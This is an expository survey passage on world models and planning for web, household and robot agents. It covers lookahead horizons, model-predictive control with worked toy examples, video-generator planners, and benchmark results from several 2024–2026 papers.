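In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models predict web pages without being trained for the task, before building their own agent. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were given a page and an action and had to choose between the real next page and a similar page from the same session. They chose correctly 54.75% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. WebDreamer's success with GPT-4o is compatible with this result, because a planner mostly has to tell a helpful click from a useless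 one, which is easier than telling apart two similar pages.

Chae and colleagues also tested whether correct predictions would help. A model had to pick the right action from ten, with or without seeing the page each action would lead to. GPT-4o chose correctly 53% of the time without the next pages and 73% with them. It could make good use of correct predictions when given them, at least when it saw the outcomes together and had only one choice to make.

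They therefore trained a world model to supply it. An agent first collected data by browsing. An algorithm then matched the elements of each page with those of the next and listed what the action had added, deleted or updated, and a language model turned each list into a short description. The world model learned to predict these descriptions, so it did not have to reproduce a page of about 4,000 tokens, most of them copied from the previous page. To choose an action, the finished agent samples several, predicts the change each would cause, and takes the one a language model values most highly. It looks one step ahead. Chae and colleagues report that it was 6.8 times as cost-efficient as an agent that searches by visiting real pages, and 5.3 times as fast.

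### Why WebDreamer gained nothing from a second step

Gu and colleagues compared horizons of one, two and three steps on a subset of Online-Mind2Web, with GPT-4o as the world model. WebDreamer beat the reactive agent at every horizon, but its advantage shrank at two and three steps.

The problem came from invented clicks, which were later actions that the imagined page did not offer. Suppose the shopping agent imagines clicking "Kitchen" and then, correctly, the kettle. It also imagines clicking "Garden" and then the kettle, although a garden page is unlikely to sell one. Both rollouts now end at the kettle. After one step, the scorer could have distinguished a page of saucepans from a page of lawnmowers, but the second step hides that difference.

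Similar errors make nearly all the plans look better than they are, so the agent's choice among them becomes closer to random. The agent does less damage than one that seeks out the worst error, but it gains little from the extra computation.

WebDreamer's short descriptions probably contributed to the invented clicks. An imagined page is only a few sentences about what has changed, with no list of its links and buttons, so there is little to check a proposed click against. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, reports a comparison of output formats by Gu and colleagues in which short descriptions competed well with full page structure at short horizons but deteriorated fastest as the horizon grew. The scorer did not reliably catch the invented clicks either, even though its prompt warns that some imagined actions may not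 be available on the real site.

The result is therefore evidence about one combination of action proposer, page format and scorer, all built around a 2024 model. It doesn't show that language models can't usefully look two clicks ahead. A proposer restricted to the links on a fully predicted page might do better, though it would depend on the world model to predict those links correctly.

SimuRA, a web agent from 2025, plans in larger steps. According to Li and colleagues, it summarizes the state of the task in ordinary language, imagines several high-level actions in a row, and scores the resulting states before acting. A high-level action such as "find the kettle and compare prices" could take half a dozen clicks, so two imagined steps can cover a long stretch of the task. Li and colleagues report that SimuRA consistently did better than planning without simulation on web-browsing tasks,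 but that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of looking further ahead from the benefit of simulating at all. Coarse steps are also risky because a summary can easily leave out details, such as the fact that a button is missing.

One system in the survey that plays out whole rollouts uses a different kind of world model. A language model translates the rules of a game into a program, and the agent then searches with that program. The program can't offer an illegal move, even at the hundredth step, unless the translation is wrong, in which case it will make the same mistake every time. Websites rarely come with rules that could be translated this way.

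### Choosing the lookahead at each step

MACURA, the algorithm that stops a rollout when its networks disagree, is based on the idea that no single horizon suits every situation. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. Before each real action, the agent picks a number of steps, K, to imagine. If K is 0, it acts at once. Otherwise, the agent proposes an action and a language-model simulator predicts the result, and they repeat this for K steps to produce a single imagined trajectory. The agent considers whether this trajectory makes progress or runs into trouble, then chooses a real action, which may differ from the first one it imagined.

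Unlike WebDreamer, the agent never chooses the highest-scoring plan from a set of candidates, which is the step that usually selects for overestimates. A single over-optimistic trajectory can still mislead it. The agent chooses K by judging how much foresight the decision needs, without the measure of simulator uncertainty that MACURA relies on.

In the simpler version of the system, a prompt asks the language model for K. In the trained version, a small extra layer on the model predicts it. Training this layer requires examples, but expert demonstrations record only what the expert did and give no indication of how far ahead the expert looked. Liu and colleagues therefore create labels by trying every k up to the maximum and keeping the one that gives the highest value of

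log p(a* | s, τ_k) − λk

Here s is the current state, a* is the expert's action, τ_k is an imagined trajectory of k steps, and λ is a penalty for each imagined step. The initial agent is fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, and p is the probability it assigns to a* given τ_k.

Suppose that the agent gives the correct click a probability of 0.3 with no lookahead, 0.5 after one imagined step and 0.6 after three, and that λ is 0.2. The three values are −1.20, −0.89 and −1.11, so the label is one step. Three steps would make the correct click slightly more likely, but the gain is smaller than the penalty for the two extra steps.

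These labels are questionable because the trajectories behind them follow the expert's own actions, so even a one-step trajectory may reveal the answer it should help to predict. The agent is then trained with reinforcement learning, earning the task's reward minus 0.2 for every imagined step and a small penalty for every real one. At this stage, lookahead increases the agent's reward only if it helps with the task.

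Liu and colleagues compared this adaptive horizon with fixed horizons on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks that take about eight actions on average. Their world model was Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model they had trained on the same kind of task. As the fixed horizon grew, the imagined states became less factually accurate, while the success rate rose to a peak at three steps and then fell. The adaptive agent succeeded more often than agents with a fixed horizon and used fewer tokens. On a scale where 0 is the token use of an agent that never imagines anything and 1 is that of an agent that always imagines the maximum (five steps here), the trained agent scored 0.21 and the simpler version 0.25. Both versions also did better than agents that chose the horizon at random, so their advantage didn't come only from varying it.

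The peak at three steps on household tasks, compared with one on the web, is roughly what one would expect, because the household world has few commands and short descriptions, and the simulator had trained on it. Li and colleagues report that trained language models can predict single steps in ALFWorld with about 99% accuracy. If the simulator in Imagine-then-Plan was that accurate, and its errors were independent, a five-step rollout would be right about 95% of the time. Compounding error would then be too small to explain the decline after three steps. Perhaps the agent also has trouble using long rollouts, or its imagined actions lead to situations that the simulator predicts less accurately.

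Foresight may account for only part of the improvement. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the simpler version completed 41.43% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 19.29% for an agent that writes out its reasoning before each action. Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that had no world model but used a similar amount of computation to generate several actions and select one. It completed 36.42% of the tasks, achieving about three quarters of the gain without imagining any future states. In WebDreamer's ablation, by contrast, reranking actions without simulation recovered only a small part of the gain.

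The results by type of task are also puzzling. The simpler version completed 31 more of the 140 tasks than the reasoning agent, and 27 of those additional successes came on tasks that only require finding one or two objects and putting them somewhere. One would expect foresight to be most useful when the agent must wash, heat or cool an object before putting it away, but the simpler version completed only two more of those 68 tasks than the reasoning agent.

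The version trained with reinforcement learning reached 88.57%. Without it, the agent reached 71.42%, compared with 70.71% for an agent that had only imitated the expert. The imagined trajectories thus added almost nothing until the agent had learned through trial and error how to use them.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model with no training on these tasks, was a worse simulator for the simpler version than 8-billion-parameter models trained on them. After reinforcement learning, the agent made up much of the difference.

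### Giving agents a perfect simulator

If mistakes in the simulator were the main obstacle, an agent with a perfect simulator should do much better. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* with four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, finding a place in a house from a first-person view, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. The world model was an exact copy of each task's environment, and at every turn the agent chose whether to try an action in the copy or take it in the environment itself.

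Nine vision-language models attempted the tasks with and without the copy. The table shows their average success rates over the four tasks and how often they used the copy at least once when it was available.

| Model | Success without the copy | Success with the copy | Attempts that used the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
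| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with access to perfect foresight, one stayed the same, and two improved by only a point or two. GPT-5 improved more on the frozen lake than it did on average, with its success rate rising from 77% to 89%.

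None of these losses can come from errors in the world model, because it made none. Of the three faults behind a bad choice, that leaves the search (which actions the agent decides to simulate) and the scoring (how it interprets the results). Qian and colleagues found problems with both. Agents simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress, or misread what the simulation had shown them. They also tended to use the simulation to check a single guess, which may show that the guess is bad but can't show that an action the agent never considered is better. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate several alternatives and compare them, which WebDreamer's program does automatically at each decision.

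Attempts with more simulations also succeeded less often, but a difficult task could cause both the extra simulations and the failure. However, when Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before every real action, average success fell further on all four tasks, and the difficulty of the tasks can't explain that drop.

The rules of the test may account for some of the loss. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each task has a limited number of turns, and a simulated action uses up a turn just as a real one does. An agent that simulates every action before taking it therefore gets half as many real moves. Each simulation also starts from the current real state, so it shows the result of just one action, which the agent could often have worked out for itself in a simple grid game.

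GPT-4o's results illustrate how much it matters whether the model runs the simulator itself. When Chae and colleagues gave it the true outcomes of ten actions and asked it to pick one, it chose correctly 20 points more often. When it had to run an exact simulator itself over a whole task, its success rate fell by four points. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it favours having a fixed program decide what to simulate and lay out the results. This may change with better models. Of the nine models given the exact simulator, only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini gained from it. They were also the strongest of the nine when they had it, and they are now more than a year old.

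## Replanning after each real action

An agent can plan several steps, execute only the first one or few, observe the result, and plan again. Control engineers call this model-predictive control (MPC). WebDreamer, for example, executes one click, reads the real page and plans again, however far ahead it has imagined. Short rollouts limit how much the world model can get wrong within a plan, and MPC keeps the agent from following a plan for long after it has gone wrong.

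### How model-predictive control works

Besides the horizon H, MPC has a second setting, the execution interval K, which is the number of real actions the agent takes between one plan and the next. K can be anything from 1 to H. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Observe the real state s.
2. Search for the sequence of H actions whose imagined rollout from s has the best score.
3. Execute the first K actions and discard the rest.
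4. Return to step 1.

If K equals H, the agent carries out each plan to its end without using new observations, which is open-loop execution. With a smaller K, execution is closed-loop, because the agent uses new observations to revise the plan before finishing it.

A common score adds up the predicted rewards and a terminal value:

J = r(ŝ₀, a₀) + γ r(ŝ₁, a₁) + … + γ^(H−1) r(ŝ_(H−1), a_(H−1)) + γ^H V(ŝ_H)

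Here ŝ₀ is the real state s, the world model predicts the later states, γ is the discount, and V estimates how well things will go after the horizon. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) uses such a score, with a critic as V. Planners given a goal image often drop the rewards and measure only the distance between the last predicted latent state and the goal image's latent state. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) describes this score for LeWorldModel, a latent world model trained on recorded images and actions. Each "action" in that setup is a block of five real steps, so even K = 1 means five steps without a new plan.

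The search usually can't try every action sequence. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples action sequences from a bell curve and, after each round, fits a new curve to the best few, called elites.

Suppose an agent at position 5 has to reach 0 in one move. CEM samples the moves −6, −4, −1, 2 and 3, and the model predicts that they will leave the agent 1, 1, 4, 7 and 8 away from the goal. The two elites are −6 and −4, so the next round samples around −5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the model overrates some moves enough for them to become the elites, CEM narrows in on that mistake in the same way, by sampling more moves like them in the next round.

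H determines how much model error can enter each score, and K determines how long the agent acts without checking its position, so lowering K does not shorten the rollouts. *LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) gives an example of how error builds up over a long rollout. If a latent world model shrinks the spread of its predicted states by 1% per step, 92% of the spread remains after the eight steps of a training clip, and the loss is easy to overlook. After 50 steps, only about 60% remains, and states that should be far apart have moved closer together. A planner with H = 50 would rank its plans by those shrunken distances even if it replanned after every action.

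### A drift that the model leaves out

An invented example shows what replanning can correct. An agent at position x on a line chooses a move u. Its actual next position is x′ = x + u + 0.1, where the 0.1 might come from a steady wind, but the agent's model leaves out this term.

The agent starts at 5 and has ten steps to reach 0. It plans ten moves of −0.5, but wind adds 0.1 at each step. If it executes all ten moves without checking its position, it ends up at 1.0.

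If the agent replans after every step, it observes that it is at 4.6 after the first move, where the model predicted 4.5. It has nine steps left, so it now plans moves of −0.511. Each new plan corrects for the wind so far. Before the last step, the agent observes its position and plans a single move to 0. The wind pushes it to 0.1, so the final error is only the drift since the last observation.

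| Execution interval K | Plans made | Final miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 |

The last 0.1 remains however often the agent replans, because every new plan leaves out the same wind. The agent would have to correct the model as well as its own position to remove that 0.1.

Replanning can also make an error grow. Suppose there is no wind, but every move carries the agent 2.5 times as far as the model predicts. From 5, the agent tries to reach 0 in one move, chooses −5 and lands at −7.5. It observes this, chooses 7.5 and lands at 11.25. Each move leaves the agent 1.5 times as far from the goal as before, so after ten moves it is about 288 away. In this example, frequent replanning helps only if each move goes in the predicted direction and less than twice the predicted distance.

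### Scoring a step the agent never reaches

In the wind example, each plan was one step shorter than the last because the agent had a deadline. MPC usually plans the same number of steps every time. If the agent always plans ten steps ahead and spreads the distance evenly over them, it plans moves of −x/10 and executes one. Its position then follows x′ = 0.9x + 0.1. The planned move and the wind cancel out at x = 1, so the agent converges to 1.0 and does no better than the open-loop plan, even though it replans after every step.

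The score causes this problem because it depends only on the predicted position after ten steps, not on when the agent moves. A plan that waits for nine steps and then covers the whole distance scores as well as one that starts moving immediately. If the search returns the waiting plan every time and the agent executes only its first step, the agent waits forever while the wind carries it away.

In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found this type of fault in planners built on world models like LeWorldModel. The planners scored the predicted state at step H but executed only K steps before replanning, so they judged each plan by a step that the controller never directly executed. The researchers fixed this on Push-T, a block-pushing task, and on a two-room task by scoring the state at step K instead. On a broader set of standard tasks,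 a running cost, which adds up the cost of every step, largely fixed it too. Either change would also work in the wind example, because waiting would then lower the score. With no limit on the size of a move, the agent would head straight for 0 and miss by only 0.1.

This result matters for judging world models as well as for building planners. The choice of scoring step may cause a low success rate under MPC that is mistaken for poor prediction by the model. Vesessook and Yang recommend that benchmarks report the replanning interval and the step at which plans are scored.

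Their repair was not enough on a deceptive navigation task with a distant doorway, where the best planner that relied on a single latent score succeeded in only 26.5% of trials, even with K and the scoring step aligned. Planners that used waypoints and a separate local controller reached 78.8% to 92.7%. Retrieving the nearest match from past data was also a strong baseline, so those success rates may not be due entirely to planning.

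### What a new observation leaves unchanged

If there is a wall at position 3 on the line but not in the model, an agent that sets off from 5 towards 0 will stop at 3. It correctly observes that it is at 3, but the model predicts that a move of −1 will take it to 2, so the agent pushes against the wall. The next observation is 3 again. The state, the model and the scorer have not changed, so the best plan is the same. A random search may vary the size of the push, but nothing steers it towards a way round.

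MPC updates the state the agent plans from, but not the model. It therefore helps most with errors that show up as a wrong position, such as drift, a slip or an outside bump. It helps much less with a wrong rule about what an action does, because the agent applies the same rule after every observation.

A scoring fault like the one in Sommer and Schilling's two-room task can also leave an agent stuck at a wall. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026), a planner executes one block of actions, replans, and still stops near a wall because its usual latent distance favours the direct route. With a different scorer but the same world model and controller, the agent goes through the doorway to the goal.

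The shopping agent runs into the same limit. Plan B, which the model rates at 0.9, depends on a button on page three that doesn't exist. Replanning after every click helps at first, because the agent reaches page three, sees that the button is missing and doesn't try to click it. But if the agent can go back to page two, and the model still predicts a button on the next page, plan B again scores 0.9 against 0.6 for plan A, and the agent returns to page three. A language-model agent may avoid this loop if its prompt includes a record of recent actions, but nothing prevents the loop if the world model receives only the current page.

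Replanning also comes too late to prevent an irreversible first action. If plan B begins with a one-click purchase of the wrong kettle, the agent observes an order confirmation and can make a new plan to cancel the order or return the kettle, but it can't go back to the moment before the purchase. Even with K = 1, the agent chooses each action based only on the model's prediction, and gets the observation that could expose a mistake only after acting.

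Frequent replanning also means frequent searching, and each search can find a new error. If each search has an independent 5% chance of returning a plan whose first action is an irreversible mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake over 20 searches is 64%. Replanning therefore can't compensate for a search that regularly picks bad first actions. A larger K would reduce the number of searches, but that doesn't make it safer, because more actions would be taken without an observation in between. As a partial remedy, Pham and Bera adjust the chosen actions after the search to keep them within permitted limits.

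### Video generators in a closed loop

Video generators are an interesting case for MPC because their predictions can look convincing and still be wrong. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2025) tested whether image and video generators helped an agent complete simulated tasks.

In one task, the agent received a photograph of a place in a house and had to get within half a metre of that place in at most 20 decisions. At each decision, a vision-language model proposed three plans of up to five moves (H = 5), and the generator predicted what the agent would see along the way. The agent then executed the first three moves of the best plan (K = 3) and replanned.

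The vision-language model alone reached the place in 51 of 144 episodes. With Wan2.1, a large video generator that took its instructions as text, it succeeded in 55. Zhang and colleagues then trained Wan2.1 on recordings of actions and the views that followed them, which raised the number to 65. Before this training, the generator already made attractive videos, but they didn't follow the proposed moves closely enough to help much.

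They examined this more directly in a task where the agent had to identify an object that was partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle. Success correlated reliably with what they call controllability, but not with how good the videos looked. They measured controllability by how closely the predicted views matched the real ones, so it is close to ordinary prediction accuracy. The result is still useful because it distinguishes a video that looks good from one that shows what the action would do.

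With one of the trained generators, raising the average number of simulations per episode from 3 to 11 also increased success on this task from 53.36% to 60.98%, even though more simulations could have given the agent more errors to exploit. Better choices of movement may account for only part of this gain, because the agent also used the generated views as extra evidence about what the object was.

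The benefit was smaller for a robot arm. The vision-language model succeeded in 44.5% of trials alone and 46.5% with the best trained generator, a difference of four trials in 200. No untrained generator improved on 44.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting contact and precise motion. But the same trained generator raised a much weaker robot policy's success rate from 24.0% to 44.7%. Perhaps the generator can filter out poor plans but is too inaccurate to choose among decent ones.

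*World-in-World* doesn't compare closed-loop with open-loop execution of the same plans, so its results indicate which generators are useful in a closed loop, but not how much the loop contributes.

*Wrist-Camera Video Diffusion as Generalizable Robot Policies* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the loop running on real robots. The system predicts what a camera on the robot's wrist will see, estimates the camera's movement from that prediction, and moves the arm accordingly. One robot closed its gripper too early and knocked a block aside. It then observed the block in its new position, planned a new approach and picked it up. Another missed the handle of a washing machine, backed away, realigned its gripper and opened the door. These examples were selected, so we can't tell from them how often such recoveries happen. Both mistakes were also errors of position, which replanning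 is well suited to correcting.

The same paper compares six video generators on physical plausibility, instruction following, and ten real attempts to put a vegetable on a piece of bread. The generator with the highest plausibility score succeeded once, and the one with the highest instruction-following score never succeeded. A generator that came second on both scores succeeded four times. Ten trials are few, but the result is consistent with the finding in *World-in-World* that a video's high score is a poor guide to success in the task.

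### How VERA's execution interval affects success

VERA, a robot system introduced in *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), uses a video generator with 14 billion parameters to predict how the scene should change as the robot completes its task. A second model, an inverse dynamics model, works out which robot actions would produce the change from each frame to the next. The robot executes the actions for the first part of the video. The system then discards the remaining frames and gives the new observations to the generator, which predicts the next video.

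Like the Imagine-then-Plan agent, VERA follows a single imagined future instead of picking the best of many. On basic tasks with a real robot arm, it succeeded in 60% of attempts. In the failed attempts, the generated video showed the robot completing the task, but errors occurred in translating the video into actions.

The researchers varied how many actions the robot executed before replanning. Success at first rose with this number, because the movements became smoother and the robot no longer replanned too often. Success fell when the intervals were very long, especially when errors accumulated during contact with an object or in tracking the motion. The main experiments therefore used an intermediate interval.

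The wind example has no such initial rise, since K = 1 gave the smallest error. The two cases probably differ because VERA samples a new video each time it replans. Two videos can show equally good ways of reaching for a cup, one from the left and one from the right. A robot that switches between them after every small movement may not complete either. Executing several actions from one video keeps the movement consistent for long enough to be useful.

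VERA's main configuration predicts four steps in the generator's compressed video and executes one before replanning. Each step covers four ordinary frames and may correspond to several low-level robot commands, so the robot may execute several commands before replanning even when K is 1 in video steps. The researchers also found that looking further ahead brought only limited benefit once the robot replanned frequently.

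### Short corrections to a trained policy

A planner can also reduce exploitation by searching only near actions that already make sense. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to robots with a trained policy. The policy controls the robot by default. A monitor estimates from the current state how close the policy is to completing the task, and a planner briefly takes over if progress seems to have stalled.

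When that happens, the system starts CEM around the policy's next sequence of actions. The samples vary mainly in the directions in which actions varied in the recorded data, so the planner mostly tries coherent movements. The same estimate of progress scores the samples. The planner therefore looks for states from which the policy can finish the task, rather than trying to complete the task itself. After a few planned actions, it returns control to the policy.

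Crosby and colleagues tested this on ten simulated kitchen tasks. They changed the starting positions of the robot and the objects, which made the policy fail more often. They ran each of the 3,000 trials with and without the corrections, from the same starting conditions. The corrections raised the average success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. They rescued 369 trials that the policy failed on its own, but spoiled 102 that it completed on its own.

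Some of the damage comes from false alarms. The monitor triggered a correction in 16% of the trials that would have succeeded without one, compared with 94% of those that would have failed. Errors in the world model also do harm. In the task of putting a wine bottle on top of a cabinet, the model sometimes predicted a successful grasp of the thin bottle when the robot was about to knock it over. This was the only one of the ten tasks in which average success fell, by one percentage point. A new observation can reveal the bottle's fall only after it has happened.

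Searching near recorded actions helped on its own. When Crosby and colleagues replaced their sampling method with smooth random variation that did not use the data, success on four of the tasks fell from 80.9% to 76.2%. They acknowledge that their method reduces exploitation without eliminating it. Staying near the policy's actions also makes the planner less likely to find solutions very different from what the policy would do.

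On a real robot that had to open a cloth lunchbox, success rose from 40% (120 trials) to 60% (50 trials). The monitor stayed inactive in 16 of those 50 trials, and all 16 succeeded. Of the other 34 trials, 14 succeeded. Every failure came after at least one alarm, so detecting trouble was not the main obstacle.

### Delay and the cost of computation

In the simulated tasks, Crosby and colleagues normally executed five planned actions before replanning. Average success was 82.3% with five actions and 81.0% with two, a difference of five successes in 400 trials, which is too small to show that either setting is better. On a real robot, replanning more often also takes time.

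Planning on the lunchbox robot took 108 milliseconds, and generating actions from the policy took another 180. The robot carried out four actions per plan, so this averaged 72 milliseconds per action, or about 14 actions per second. Replanning after every action would have taken 288 milliseconds each time, limiting the robot to about 3.5 actions per second. Even with four actions per plan, the corrected robot carried out 20% fewer actions within the 30-second limit than the policy alone.

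Delay can also reduce the benefit of a new observation. In the wind example, suppose planning takes as long as three moves and the wind keeps blowing meanwhile. The agent's observation is then off by 0.3 by the time it acts.

| Execution interval K | Total time, in moves | Final miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 13 | 1.3 |

Replanning after every move still gives the smallest miss, but it takes three times as long as following one plan. If the task must be finished within 20 moves, K = 1 is no longer possible. On a website that stays the same while the agent thinks, the delay makes the task slower and more expensive, but it doesn't make the observation less accurate.

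The size of the world model therefore affects how often an agent can observe. The model in *Back on Track* has about 30 million parameters and predicts compact image features instead of full video. It can simulate one 16-step rollout in 9.5 milliseconds, or 256 in parallel in 44.2 milliseconds. Crosby and colleagues cite two systems that use video models for similar corrections and need about 2 and 20 seconds for each one. The comparison is rough because the systems ran on different hardware with different policies. *Robotic Video World Models*, a survey (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), also describes the computation needed to run video models as a fundamental limitation. A robot that needs 20 seconds to plan must either pause or execute a long stretch of each plan relying on the model's predictions instead of new observations.

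## What a planner misses beyond its horizon

Short rollouts keep many of a world model's errors out of a plan, but they also leave out whatever happens after they end. Suppose the shopping agent could get the kettle at half price with a voucher code from another page. It would have to open the voucher page, copy the code, return to the kettle and put it in the basket, so the benefit appears only at step four. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares a page of vouchers with a basket that already holds the kettle, so it chooses the basket and pays full price, even though the world model predicted both pages correctly.

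A planner with a short horizon can choose badly when the goal is far away, even if the route is direct. If the goal is thirty steps away and the planner imagines five, every candidate plan ends far from the goal, and the scores hardly differ. A small prediction error, or luck in the search, can then decide which plan the planner chooses. So although a short horizon lets fewer errors into each score, it can also allow smaller errors to change the choice of plan.

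### The plannable range

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measures how far away a goal can be before a planner's scores stop being useful. The experiments use Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons or moves objects. Each world model combines an image encoder, pretrained on general images or video, with a predictor that forecasts the encoder's output after an action. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for V-JEPA 2.1, the most consistent of the five encoders tested.

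The test starts at a point in a successful expert demonstration. The model predicts the states that would follow from the expert's next H actions and from each of 100 random action sequences of the same length. The target is the state the expert reached L steps later, and each sequence is scored by the smallest distance between the target and any state in its rollout. The expert percentile is the percentage of random sequences with a smaller distance than the expert's. It is 0 if no random sequence gets closer than the expert's and 50 if the scores are no better than chance. The plannable range is the largest tested L at which the average percentile is at most 10.

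The table shows the average expert percentile on four tasks with doors and drawers.

| Steps imagined (H) | Target 5 steps ahead | Target 10 steps ahead | Target 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 5.16 | 32.90 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 15.71 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With five imagined steps, the plannable range was ten steps. It was between five and ten for all five encoders, while the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to complete the sixteen tasks in the main evaluation. With twenty imagined steps, the range rose to at least twenty, the largest distance tested. The range therefore depends on the whole planning set-up, including the rollout length, and not only on the world model.

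The measurements show both problems. The best random sequence came 40% closer than the average one to a target five steps ahead, but only 7% closer to a target twenty steps ahead, so the scores differed much less between sequences. On the task of closing a drawer, five-step scores were misleading when the target was twenty steps away, with about 75% of the random sequences scoring better than the expert's. Perhaps the gripper had to move around the drawer before it could push.

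Training the predictor on five consecutive predictions instead of one extended its range from five to ten steps, but training on twenty did not extend it further. A predictor 81 times larger forecast more accurately, but its range after training on five consecutive predictions was still ten steps.

The test is lenient because random actions are easy to beat. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced them with moderately altered copies of the expert's actions, the percentile for a target twenty steps ahead was 12.25, just outside the threshold, even with a rollout that reached the target.

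### Longer rollouts, feedback and closer targets

Ranking an expert's actions is easier than completing a task, so Alrasheed and colleagues also let the planner control the arm. They ran sixteen tasks with twenty episodes each and gave every planner the same starting conditions. The planner received an image of the completed task and searched with CEM. In one condition, it replanned from a new observation after every step, while in another it saw only the first observation and then replanned from its own predictions.

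| Steps imagined | Target | Success without new observations | Success with new observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Completed task | 23% | 30% |
| 30 | Completed task | 36% | 52% |
| 30, with fewer candidates | Completed task | – | 47% |
| 5 | Expert subgoals 5 steps ahead | – | 76% |

New observations added about 8 percentage points to the success rate with five-step rollouts and about 16 with thirty-step rollouts. An observation corrects the planner's starting point, but that helps little if the scores can't show which action to take next.

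Thirty-step rollouts need six times as much computation as five-step rollouts. Alrasheed and colleagues cut the number of candidates from 100 to 17 so that the thirty-step planner used no more computation than the five-step planner, and its success rate was still 47%. Looking further ahead therefore helped more than comparing more plans. On three tasks that the five-step planner always failed, it still had no success in 60 attempts when given ten times as many candidates.

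Longer rollouts did not always help. Without new observations, success at closing a door fell from 85% to 35% when the rollout grew from five steps to thirty. The gain was also smaller when the goal image came from another episode, where the objects could be in different positions. Success then rose from 25% to 32%, with seven tasks improving and five getting worse. This case is closer to ordinary use, where no image of the finished task exists in advance.

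Nearby subgoals helped most, raising success from 30% to 76%, with 146 episodes gained and none lost. To choose a subgoal, the planner finds the state in an expert demonstration that looks most like the current one, then aims for the state five steps later. The world model also contributed, since an untrained predictor with the same kind of subgoals succeeded in 0.8% of episodes in a related comparison. But the demonstration came from the same episode, so the expert had already solved the long-range part of the problem.

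With such subgoals, the planner could also act for longer between observations. On four variants of familiar tasks, its success rate stayed above 90% with up to ten steps between observations but collapsed at 25.

### The same failure with a perfect model

To test whether prediction errors caused the failures with distant targets, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly. They also measured distance using the true positions of the hand and the objects. With five imagined steps, the planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead and in 41% when it was twenty steps ahead.

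No part of that loss can come from prediction error. Of the three faults that can lead to a bad choice, it points to the scorer, which measures closeness to the target when the planner needs a measure of progress. The learned model reached 76% with near targets and 40% with far ones. A perfect model was therefore worth 16 points for near targets and almost nothing for far ones. (The comparison is approximate because the two planners measure distance differently.)

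Prediction error matters again once the rollout reaches the target. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps ahead, extending the rollout from five to twenty steps raised success from 3.8% to 55.0% with the simulator, but only from 16.9% to 36.9% with the learned model. This fits the usual argument for short rollouts better than the 92% and 41% do, because a planner gains less from a longer rollout when its model is imperfect.

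### Choosing among a policy's proposals

A planner can also avoid searching through all possible actions. Alrasheed and colleagues combined their world model with π₀, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot actions. At each step, π₀ proposed eight action sequences. The world model imagined five steps of each, and the robot began the sequence that came closest to an expert subgoal.

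This raised success on the sixteen tasks from 65% to 77%, and success did not fall on any task. When an untrained predictor made the choice, the robot did worse than π₀ alone. On the seven tasks where π₀ had room to improve, the learned model achieved 82% of the exact simulator's gain. The learned model may have come so close partly because the planner had only eight plausible proposals to choose from, which gave it few chances to find a large prediction error.

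The planner can choose only from the policy's proposals. Selection raised success from 25% to 49% on variants of familiar tasks, but only from 2.5% to 6.2% on tasks with new objects or movements, where π₀ hardly ever succeeded. Success stopped improving beyond sixteen proposals. The selection also relied on expert subgoals, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have.

### Finding subgoals without an expert

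*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* takes subgoals from the world model's training recordings. Its planner, Graph Anchors, first builds a map of recorded frames, linking consecutive frames of the same recording and frames from different recordings whose latent states are very close. At each decision, the planner finds the frame most like the present view, computes the shortest path from it to the goal, and uses a frame a few links along that path as the subgoal. It then searches for actions with the same CEM and world model as before.

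The map works because latent distance is reliable only over short distances. In the PointMaze-Medium maze, the researchers took pairs of recorded states in which one was known to be closer to the goal. Latent distance nearly always identified the closer state next to the goal, but six links away it did so in only 59% of cases, not much better than chance. The encoder was probably not the cause, because distance between raw pixels became unreliable just as fast, and two views of a maze can look alike even when there is a wall between them.

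For goals 200 steps away in this maze, LeWorldModel's usual planner succeeded in 13% of trials and Graph Anchors in 85%. Doubling the usual planner's horizon did not help, and it succeeded in 12%. The doubled rollout covered only 50 of the 200 steps and still ended far from the goal, so this result need not contradict the benefit of longer rollouts in Meta-World.

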